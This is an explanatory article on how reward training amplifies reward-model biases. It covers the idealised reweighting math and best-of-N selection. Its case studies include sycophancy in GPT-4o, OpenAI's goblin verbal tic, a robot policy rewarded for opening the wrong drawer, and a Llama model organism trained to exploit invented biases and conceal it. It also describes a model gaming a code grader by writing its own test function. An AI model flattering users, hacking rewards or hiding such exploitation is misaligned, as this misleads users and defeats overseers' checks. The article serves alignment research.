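The search also avoids features that need major changes to an answer, because rewriting can't isolate them well. It is therefore poorly suited to finding a preference for agreement over correction, since turning one into the other may mean replacing the whole answer. Sampling under instructions can test that preference, but the resulting answers also differ in style, as described above.

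The choice of judge can also hide biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, three language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. One of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same family as the judge that Wang and colleagues used. If the newer judge shares this preference, their search would not count flattery as a bias, however much the reward model favoured it. The manual check at the end only removes candidates, so it could not add flattery back. Checking against known correct answers avoids this problem, but it helps little with judging tone or whether a recipe needs chocolate.

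Any of these methods can also miss a bias that appears only on certain prompts. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. A preference for chocolate in recipes could go unnoticed in the same way if recipes made up a small part of the test set. Testing each topic separately helps, but someone still has to choose the topics.

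A policy may not learn a bias found in the reward model. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces before the researchers added them, and Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never learn a feature so far from its usual writing. Whether it does depends partly on how often the policy already writes answers with that feature, and on how strongly training favours them.

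## Calculating how far optimisation amplifies a bias

If a reward model gives extra points for chocolate, training against it should make chocolate soups more common. The size of the increase depends on how often the policy already writes such recipes, how many extra points they earn, and how strongly training favours high scores. Shapira and colleagues combine these three factors in a formula that is exact for an idealised version of training.

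### The ideal result of reward training

Reinforcement learning maximises the objective given earlier, E[ r(x, y) ] − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π_base ). Suppose training could pick any distribution over answers for each prompt, without the limits of a real network or a finite number of samples. The best choice is then

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp( β·r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr), then divides by Z(x), the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. As before, β means optimisation pressure. Some papers instead use β for the strength of the penalty, which makes the multiplier exp(r/β).

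To see why this is the best choice, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives r = (1/β) · ( log( π*/π_base ) + log Z ). Substituting this into the objective turns it, for any policy π, into

(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL( π ‖ π* )

Here log Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when π equals π*, so every other policy does worse.

Reweighting changes the relative probability of two answers based only on their scores. Answers with equal scores keep the same relative probability, and if one answer scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e^β. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

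To follow a particular behaviour through training, let g(x, y) be 1 if the recipe contains chocolate and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 gives the change in its average:

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov( g, exp(βr) ) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. After training, the average of g is the starting model's average of g · exp(βr), divided by Z. Because Z is the starting model's average of exp(βr), subtracting the starting average of g leaves the covariance of g and exp(βr), divided by Z.

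Shapira and colleagues use the theorem to study agreement with false beliefs, but it holds for any bounded, measurable g. In practice, g can be anything one could count or rate on a fixed scale, so the theorem applies equally to mentions of chocolate, invented quotations and missing medical advice.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, Corollary 2 puts the change in a more usable form. Let p₁ be the share of starting answers with the feature and p₀ the share without it. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(βr) in the two groups. Then

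change in share = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Since Z equals p₁m₁ + p₀m₀, training multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀. The feature therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

### From one recipe in a hundred to most of them

Suppose the starting model puts chocolate in 1% of its soup recipes, and the reward model adds a constant bonus of δ points to recipes with chocolate. Apart from the bonus, these recipes score like the others. Then m₁ is exp(βδ) times m₀, so training multiplies the odds of chocolate by exp(βδ).

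| βδ | Odds multiplied by | Share of recipes with chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 92% |

The amplification depends only on the product βδ. A bonus of 0.1 points might look negligible in a test of the reward model, but at β = 50 it has the same effect as a bonus of 5 points at β = 1.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this growth but doesn't prevent it. With β = 3 and a one-point bonus, raising the share of biased responses from 1% to 17% adds 0.16 points to the average reward, more than the 0.11-point penalty. Raising the share to 60% would add 0.59 points but incur a 0.70-point penalty, so the total would be lower than if the model hadn't changed.

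The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far training could amplify a measured bias. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B gave invented details an average bonus of 2.52 points. If a policy invented details in 1% of its answers to questions about fictitious events, and the bonus were the same each time, ideal training would raise the rate to 11% at β = 1 and 61% at β = 2. In practice, the bonus varies between answers, and invented details may occur alongside other features that raise or lower the reward.

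### Content the policy never writes

Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so content that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however large the reward. The triple spaces that never appeared in the sampled answers are a less extreme example of this.

In the ideal case, a very small starting probability, unlike a zero one, only delays amplification. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is confident, because p₁p₀ is then close to zero. This is true at moderate optimisation pressure. If chocolate starts in one recipe in 10,000, a βδ of 3 raises its share only to 0.2%, but a βδ of 10 raises it to 69%.

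Real training can miss rare features that the formula would amplify, because the algorithm can reinforce only the answers it samples. If a training run samples a million answers, a feature that occurs once in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of appearing even once. But supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain the feature would raise its starting probability. A real network also generalises between similar answers, which the formula doesn't account for, so rewarding double spaces might make triple spaces more likely.

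### Amplification by best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling also reweights the starting model's answers, and here no idealisation is needed. An answer wins if none of the other N − 1 samples scores higher. Let U(y) be the proportion of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. The chance that y beats the other samples is U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the probability of y by N · U(y)^(N−1). Theorem 3 follows in the same way as Theorem 1:

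average of g after selection − average of g before = N · Cov( g, U^(N−1) )

This assumes that ties for the top score don't occur.

Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring answer, whether it wins by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. If 1% of recipes contain chocolate and those recipes always score highest, the user sees chocolate unless all N samples lack it. The probability of seeing chocolate is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.01)^N, which is 15% at N = 16 and 47% at N = 64.

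These figures are upper limits. Selection can never raise a feature's share by more than a factor of N, and it usually raises it by less because other features also affect the score. If scores follow a normal distribution and chocolate adds one standard deviation, selection with N = 16 raises the share of recipes with chocolate from 1% to about 4%.

### When the average reward points the wrong way

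The reward tilt compares average scores, while the formulas above compare averages of exp(βr). The two agree when β is small, because exp(βr) is then close to 1 + βr, and the change in a feature's share is approximately β · p₁ · p₀ times the tilt. Theorem 2 extends this to a set of prompts. If the covariance between the feature and the reward is positive on average across the prompts, some range of small β makes the feature more common overall.

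A prompt on which the starting model is undecided, with p₁ near 50%, counts for about 25 times as much in this average as a prompt with the same tilt and p₁ at 1%. The share of prompts with a positive tilt, which Shapira and colleagues measured at 30–40%, therefore doesn't determine whether agreement would rise or fall across the whole set.

At stronger pressure, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the average, because the exponential magnifies them. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind, which the following numbers illustrate. Half of the starting model's answers agree with the user's mistake, and all of them score 1. The other half correct it. Of these corrections, 99% score 0, and 1% are explained so well that they score 5. Corrections average only 0.05, so the tilt towards agreement is +0.95. Agreement rises at first, from 50% to 60% at β = 0.5, but falls back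 to 52% at β = 1. At β = 2 it is 3%, because most answers are now the corrections that score 5.

The reversal can also strengthen the bias. In the earlier example, where one in ten agreeing answers cited an invented study, the tilt was −0.09. This predicts less agreement after training, but the prediction holds only for β below about 0.1. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.35.

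A tilt close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimise. Researchers who have sampled enough answers to measure the tilt can also compare the averages of exp(βr) at several values of β, as Shapira and colleagues do in their test procedure. At large β, however, the result depends on the highest scores, which a sample of 64 answers may not contain. Shapira and colleagues also show score distributions for three randomly chosen prompts that are skewed to different degrees, so these reversals may also occur outside constructed examples.

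### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the tilt predicts the effect of best-of-N sampling. They split the prompts from their tilt measurements by whether the tilt was positive or negative. A different language model, a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3, then wrote N answers to each prompt, and the same reward model picked the best. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on the positive-tilt prompts and less often on the negative-tilt prompts.

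Part of this result follows from the test's design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The useful finding is that a tilt measured on one model's instructed answers predicted the direction of change in another model's answers. The test doesn't show whether the tilt predicts the size of the change.

The researchers also compared the fine-tuned Llama model with a public checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that other developers had trained further from the same starting point. Those developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The PPO checkpoint agreed with users' mistakes more often across the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the theory than the best-of-N test. The tilt was negative on most prompts, so the overall rise in agreement needs an explanation, such as larger tilts on the positive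 prompts or a starting model that was more undecided on them. Shapira and colleagues also don't establish that the reward models they measured resemble the one used to train the checkpoint.

In an earlier experiment, Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. As they optimised harder, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. A tilt that is positive for some kinds of prompt and negative for others would produce this pattern.

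In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with PPO against reward models that score an attempt from camera images and a written instruction. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Over five training runs against a reward model called Robometer, success rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 10.9 points. Five runs that used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

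On average, Robometer rated opening the wrong drawer about as highly as opening the right one, and it gave low scores to the far more common attempts in which the robot achieved little. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored well above the average attempt, so training made it more common and made the low-scoring failures rarer. Someone checking the reward model's overall accuracy, or the policy's rising success rate, would have missed the problem.

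A bias can grow under moderate training even when the reward model scores good answers without it higher. Suppose that, before training, 20% of a model's soup recipes are excellent and score 2, 10% are sound recipes spoiled by chocolate and score 1.5, and the remaining 70% are muddled and score 0. At β = 1, recipes with chocolate rise from 10% to 17% because they replace some of the muddled ones. At β = 4, they fall to 6% because the excellent recipes make up nearly all the output.

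Luo and colleagues also predicted the effect of training in a second task, in which a robot had to stack a target cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did not stack the target. Before training, the researchers scored the starting policy's attempts in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training against Robometer would favour the decoy in one of them. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

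These results support the formula as a guide to what full reinforcement learning does, which best-of-N sampling cannot show. But it is harder to know which answers an inserted feature will replace in a language model, because its answers can differ in countless ways, whereas a robot's attempts fall into a few outcomes that a simulator can label.

### A result that depended on the set-up

Even when training clearly amplifies a behaviour, the cause may be an unusual feature of the experiment. Earlier studies had induced misleading behaviour deliberately, for example through prompts or special training data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that it emerged from a standard training procedure, which made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

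In one experiment, a policy built on Llama-2-7B answered questions about long stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. It chose between two options and wrote an argument for its choice. A reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena scored each answer, and PPO trained the policy to raise the score. People had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. They accepted the policy's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, although its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

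Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran the training code for this experiment and reported the results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the ICLR machine-learning conference. At first they got the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. They also noticed that each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

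The cause was in the code, which cut each story to about 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions of the training stories, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, without any of the story.

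A reward model that isn't given the story can score how plausible an argument sounds, but it has almost no means of giving correct answers higher scores. The covariance between correctness and exp(βr) is then close to zero, so by Theorem 1, training should do little for accuracy. Confident wording and invented evidence can still raise the score, and training will amplify them.

Chandna and colleagues then made three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts much longer inputs. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model's input showed which quotations matched the story. With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

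A further run kept the new model and prompts but gave the policy shortened stories and again withheld the stories from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, although it had in the original run. Withholding the stories did not bring back the reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the intended task), so the missing information cannot be its only cause, although the post's summary says it is. The old model or the old prompts must also have contributed, but the researchers did not have the computing budget to find out which.

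The failed reproduction is also narrower than the original study. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so they did not measure whether people found the new policy's wrong answers more convincing. They retrained only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They found that the code also left out the story in the version with a task-specific reward model, but they did not run a corrected experiment for it. In a separate programming experiment, they found that the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this mattered.

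Wen and colleagues defend the missing information as part of the design in a reply included in a longer version of the post. They say that real evaluators often lack the time to check a long document, and that many companies shorten texts during training because they cannot afford to use the full versions. This reasonably describes some training, but the original paper did not mention these choices and described its procedure as standard. The results are better evidence about training with a grader that cannot check the answer than about preference training in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment reveals little about how strong the effect is when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it.

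## Tracing a habit in a deployed model to its reward signal

The experiments described so far begin with a known reward and measure its effect on a policy. When a deployed model develops an odd habit, its developers have to work backwards from the behaviour to the reward, dataset or instruction that produced it. In April 2026 OpenAI published an account of one such search, which began after its models started using goblins and gremlins as metaphors in ordinary answers.

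### A habit that no test had flagged

Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. By that definition, mentioning goblins is a tic in advice about ovens but not in a story about goblins.

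No evaluation or training metric had revealed the problem. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. The company did not publish the underlying rates, so the 175% rise could be from 4 answers in a million to 11, or from 4 in a hundred to 11.

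*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simple text search can find a single noun. A reward that made a model slightly overconfident, or changed how it framed ambiguous questions, would be much harder to notice.

### From the personality to the reward

Creature words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI ran a second analysis. This time it found that the words were especially frequent in responses to users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for this setting, a standing instruction that the developer places before the conversation, told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to counter pretension with playful language.

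Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore roughly 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. That is a fair argument against a general trend in the training text, but the system prompt alone could still have caused the concentration. A model told to be playful might mention goblins more often even if no reward had favoured them. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about games and fantasy.

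OpenAI then examined the rewards. With help from Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI compared the model's answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This measures the reward tilt for creature words, but OpenAI reports only its direction. It doesn't say how many points mentioning a goblin added or how many datasets the audit covered. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If creature words had no relation to the reward, and each dataset were equally likely to come out positive or negative, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI was also comparing several rewards, which raises the chance that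 one would stand out by luck, but it already had a reason to suspect this one.

The comparison does not establish that the reward responded to the words themselves, since answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways. OpenAI's description is consistent with either explanation. OpenAI says that it gave particularly high rewards to creature metaphors, but also that it rewarded a playful style and that some of the rewarded answers happened to contain the tic. Removing only the goblins from those answers and scoring them again would show which explanation is right.

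### How the habit reached other conversations

OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. To find out why, the company tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

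The same relative rise can produce very different absolute increases. If mentions rose from 1% to 10% of answers under Nerdy and from 0.01% to 0.1% elsewhere, both rates grew tenfold and the first stayed 100 times the second. So if the actual rises were nearly proportional, most of the concentration under Nerdy must have existed before that training, because of the prompt's wording or earlier training. The concentration led OpenAI to the right reward, but it doesn't measure the reward's effect.

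A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one context can make them more likely in another. The amplification formula cannot account for this spread because it treats each prompt separately.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that such spread is not inevitable. They generated answers to ordinary questions, with goblins mentioned in every answer, then fine-tuned separate copies of two small models on these answers, each copy under a different system prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in an average of 39.4% under others. The habit spread much less when the researchers trained under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average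 under other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the model's default persona, the helpful assistant it presents without a system prompt. They propose that training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes what all contexts share, while training under a prompt that evokes a more distant one changes something specific to that prompt. To test this, they averaged each model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and measured the distance from the average with no system prompt. Across four trained behaviours, more distant prompts tended to produce narrower habits, with a mean correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

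How far the habit spreads also depends on the model's earlier training. The researchers trained a fresh model to mention goblins under each of three system prompts. On average, it did so in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and only 0.4% under others. They then repeated this with a model that had already learned to mention goblins without any system prompt. Its rate outside the chosen prompts rose by about 22 points, from 46.4% of answers before the second round of training to 68.0% afterwards.

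This may explain OpenAI's result. Goblins had already become more common in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, so the effects of a later round of Nerdy training may have spread more easily than in a model without the habit. But the goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, with a goblin in every training example, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that favoured goblins in some answers.

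Zhao and colleagues did use a reward in another experiment, training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems. The model could exploit the grader by defining its own test function. The training prompt described an expert Python programmer. The model never used the exploit before training, but afterwards it did so in 49.8% of its answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt with an instruction not to engage in reward hacking. A reward applied under one prompt can therefore change behaviour under others, although the programmer prompt is perhaps less distinctive than a nerdy mentor prompt.

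### The feedback loop and GPT-5.5

The goblin habit also spread through reused answers. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some high-scoring answers contain goblins, and the model begins to mention goblins more often. Some of that output then enters the fine-tuning data, which makes the model still more likely to mention them. The examples contain no record of the reward that selected them, and they can teach the habit in contexts where that reward never applied.

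Suppose goblins appear in one answer in 10,000, and each generation of reinforcement learning triples their share. If each generation's training examples came from the previous model, it would start from that model's final rate, and the share would reach 27 in 10,000 after three generations, rather than the 3 in 10,000 it would reach if every generation started from the original rate. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because each new generation has a new starting model that already mentions goblins.

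GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. The search also showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI identified the cause, so it could have learned the habit from these examples.

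The examples may not be the whole explanation. A model that launches without a personality may still have been trained with the reward for that personality, and OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 was. The post also doesn't include how many of the examples earlier models had written, or what share of the data they made up.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less frequent in GPT-5.4's answers. Going by the earlier shares, removing Nerdy would cut mentions by about two-thirds even if the model stayed the same, so the drop doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 had unlearned anything. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words.

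These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When employees noticed the goblins while testing it in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's system prompt. The instruction, reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who preferred to keep the goblins.

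An instruction of this kind can suppress a trained habit without removing it. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B until it accepted every harmful request in their evaluation. When given a system prompt to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

### What the account does not establish

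OpenAI investigated its own product and published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check or repeat the audit. Most of the figures in the summary are relative.

The account also doesn't explain how OpenAI built the Nerdy reward. It could have been a reward model trained on human comparisons, or a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality. Mother Jones attributes the habit to high rankings from human evaluators, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention any. If people never compared the answers, there is no human preference for goblins to explain, and the fault may lie in a rubric or in the grading model. The case is good evidence that a reward can lead a deployed model to insert unrequested content into its answers, but not that human comparisons were the source.

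### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update in which users' judgements did feed into the reward. It released this new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

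In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose from several default personalities. The personalities it later offered included one called Nerdy.

The longer account, published on 2 May, describes an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI says that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed the use of fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

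Changes that are acceptable separately could have this effect when combined. OpenAI published no figures of this kind, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose flattering answers score 0.5 points lower than candid ones on the main reward and 1 point higher on user ratings. If user ratings get a quarter of the total weight, flattery still loses by 0.125 points. Now suppose a different change reduces the main reward's penalty for flattery from 0.5 to 0.3. Flattery still loses if user ratings carry no weight. With both changes, however, flattery wins by 0.75 × (−0.3) + 0.25 × 1, or 0.025 points. A team that tested each change alone would find that the reward still favoured candour.

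OpenAI's tests before launch missed the sycophancy for different reasons. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, looked good, but none of those used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But the measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which favor agreeable answers for much the same reasons as the new training signal, so a more flattering model can score as an improvement.

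Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user metrics look good.

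The evidence that a reward caused the behavior is weaker here than in the goblin case. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. It doesn't report how the user-feedback reward scored flattering and candid answers to the same prompts, or any results from training a model without that reward. The explanation is still plausible, partly because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also gave higher ratings to replies that affirmed them.

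### Separating a reward from other causes

The system prompt is the easiest possible cause to test, because a researcher can remove it and send the same questions again. Before OpenAI published its explanation, some people wondered whether the instruction in Codex was causing the talk of goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, quotes a statement from the model-comparison site LM Arena that GPT-5.5 also used creature words there, without any such instruction. The instruction therefore cannot explain all the talk of goblins. The habit could still have come from any stage of training, so this evidence alone does not show that a reward caused it.

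The same post treats the results of a small test as evidence against a cause in preference training, but such a test can easily mislead. The test gave several OpenAI models a handful of prompts, usually ten times each, with and without the Codex system prompt. GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten attempts when asked what it would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. A model that mentioned goblins in 5% of its answers would still mention none in ten attempts about 60% of the time. Most of the prompts also asked for a single word, which leaves no room for the metaphors that users had complained about.

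Researchers can test whether a word habit comes from the pretraining text by comparing a model before and after preference training. A word that is already common in the earlier version's output probably came from the text. That is a possibility for "gremlin", which engineers have long used for mysterious faults. Juzek and Ward (2025) made such a comparison in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, using words that language models are known to overuse, such as "nuanced". They gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and asked for continuations. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also been through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and safety training. The fully trained version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often.

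Pretraining text alone cannot explain that difference, but the supervised examples could. Juzek and Ward therefore also tested whether people prefer the overused words. They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each participant chose between pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the overused words and one with few. After removing careless responses, the researchers found that participants chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

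That preference supports a role for human feedback, but the preference is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. In the idealised calculation, a bonus that small would make a rare word 84 times as common only at an optimisation pressure of about β = 46. Training may have applied that much pressure, or Meta's raters may have had stronger preferences than these participants. If neither is true, the supervised examples probably contributed too.

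Comparing a model's training stages may not be enough to find the reward behind a habit. If GPT-5.5 started mentioning goblins during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, the immediate cause would be the training text. But that text may mention goblins because of a reward used to train an earlier model, so researchers would also have to trace where the examples came from.

An audit of the rewards, like the one OpenAI ran on Nerdy, adds evidence that a particular reward could have produced the habit. The most direct test is to train the same model several times and change only that reward. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to an answer with a heart emoji, which Meta's chatbot calls a Love Reaction. They used it to train three versions of a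 Llama model, with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the Love reward.

In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 and 0.3 weights raised the rate of Love Reactions by 9.7% and 28% over the version with no Love reward. The answers became bubblier, and their average helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased. When the researchers optimised too hard for the Love reward, the model began adding "Bye! Sending Love!" to its answers. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had probably learned to associate farewells with hearts.

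All three versions started from the same model and differed only in the weight on one reward, so neither the pretraining text nor a system prompt can explain their differences. A comparable test for the goblins would repeat part of GPT-5.4's training with and without the Nerdy reward. Both runs would need fine-tuning data free of stray creature words, so that the model could not pick up the habit again from old examples.

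## Training a model to exploit reward-model biases, and testing what it learned

The researchers at Meta could isolate the effect of one reward because they controlled the training. Someone who audits another developer's model has no such control and may not know whether the model has a hidden flaw. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the method failed or there was nothing to find. Researchers therefore build model organisms, models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. Because they know what caused the flaw, they can check whether a test's result is correct.

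Anthropic built a model organism of this kind in 2025. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, it was a version of Claude Haiku that exploited biases in reward models, and four teams of people investigated it without knowing its aim. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues replicated it on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the new model with its training data. The model was first trained on documents about the biases, then learned from pairs of answers to exploit them, and finally learned to conceal that it was doing so.

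### Fifty-two invented biases

The first stage was synthetic document fine-tuning, which teaches a model a belief by training it on generated articles, memos and papers that treat the belief as true. As in pretraining, Llama learned to predict plain text, with no conversation. The documents present the 52 invented biases as real and cite a supposed Oxford study as evidence.

| What reward models supposedly favour | Example in an answer |
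|---|---|
| Chocolate in recipes | Chocolate in a Caesar salad dressing |
| Python variable names in camelCase | "userName", where Python programmers would write "user_name" |
| Unnecessary decimal places | "July has 31.0 days" |
| A country's population in brackets after its name | "Lebanon (population 5.8 million)" |
| Asking about the user's favourite sports teams | Asking this after giving the diameter of a basketball |
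| Film recommendations | Suggesting a documentary after explaining photosynthesis |
| Health answers that don't suggest seeing a doctor | Offering only home remedies to someone who has vomited blood for two days |

The last row shows one of about a dozen penalties, which a model exploits by leaving something out. Others penalise loanwords, scientific plant names, mentions of climate change and advice to stretch.

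Invented biases suit this experiment better than real ones. Llama had already had ordinary preference training, which may have taught it to write long answers or use lists. Nothing in its earlier training would have taught it to put chocolate in hummus, so if chocolate becomes common after the new training, that training is almost certainly the cause.

The replication used the same documents as the original study but left out the short tag that preceded each one. Højmark and colleagues dropped a similar tag from their own document training because training with it partly suppressed what the model had learned whenever the tag was absent. Leaving out the tag may therefore have made Llama more likely to use the biases in conversation.

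### Scoring six answers to one prompt

The original study used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach its model to exploit the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues used only DPO, because reinforcement learning needs more complicated software.

The researchers took prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and sampled six answers to each from the document-trained model. For four of the six, they told the model that it was undergoing RLHF and that its goal was to maximise the reward model's score. They also wrote the opening lines of the model's private plan, which set out to exploit the biases from the Oxford study. The model wrote the other two answers without any instructions. The researchers discarded the plans and kept the final answers.

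A language model then graded each answer. It listed the biases that the answer had a clear opportunity to exploit and, separately, those that the answer did exploit. The reward was the number of biases that appeared on both lists. The first list is needed because some biases are penalties, which an answer exploits by leaving something out. Without that list, a hummus recipe would earn a point for not telling the reader to see a doctor.

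Suppose a user asks for a hummus recipe. The answers and scores in this table are invented to illustrate the method.

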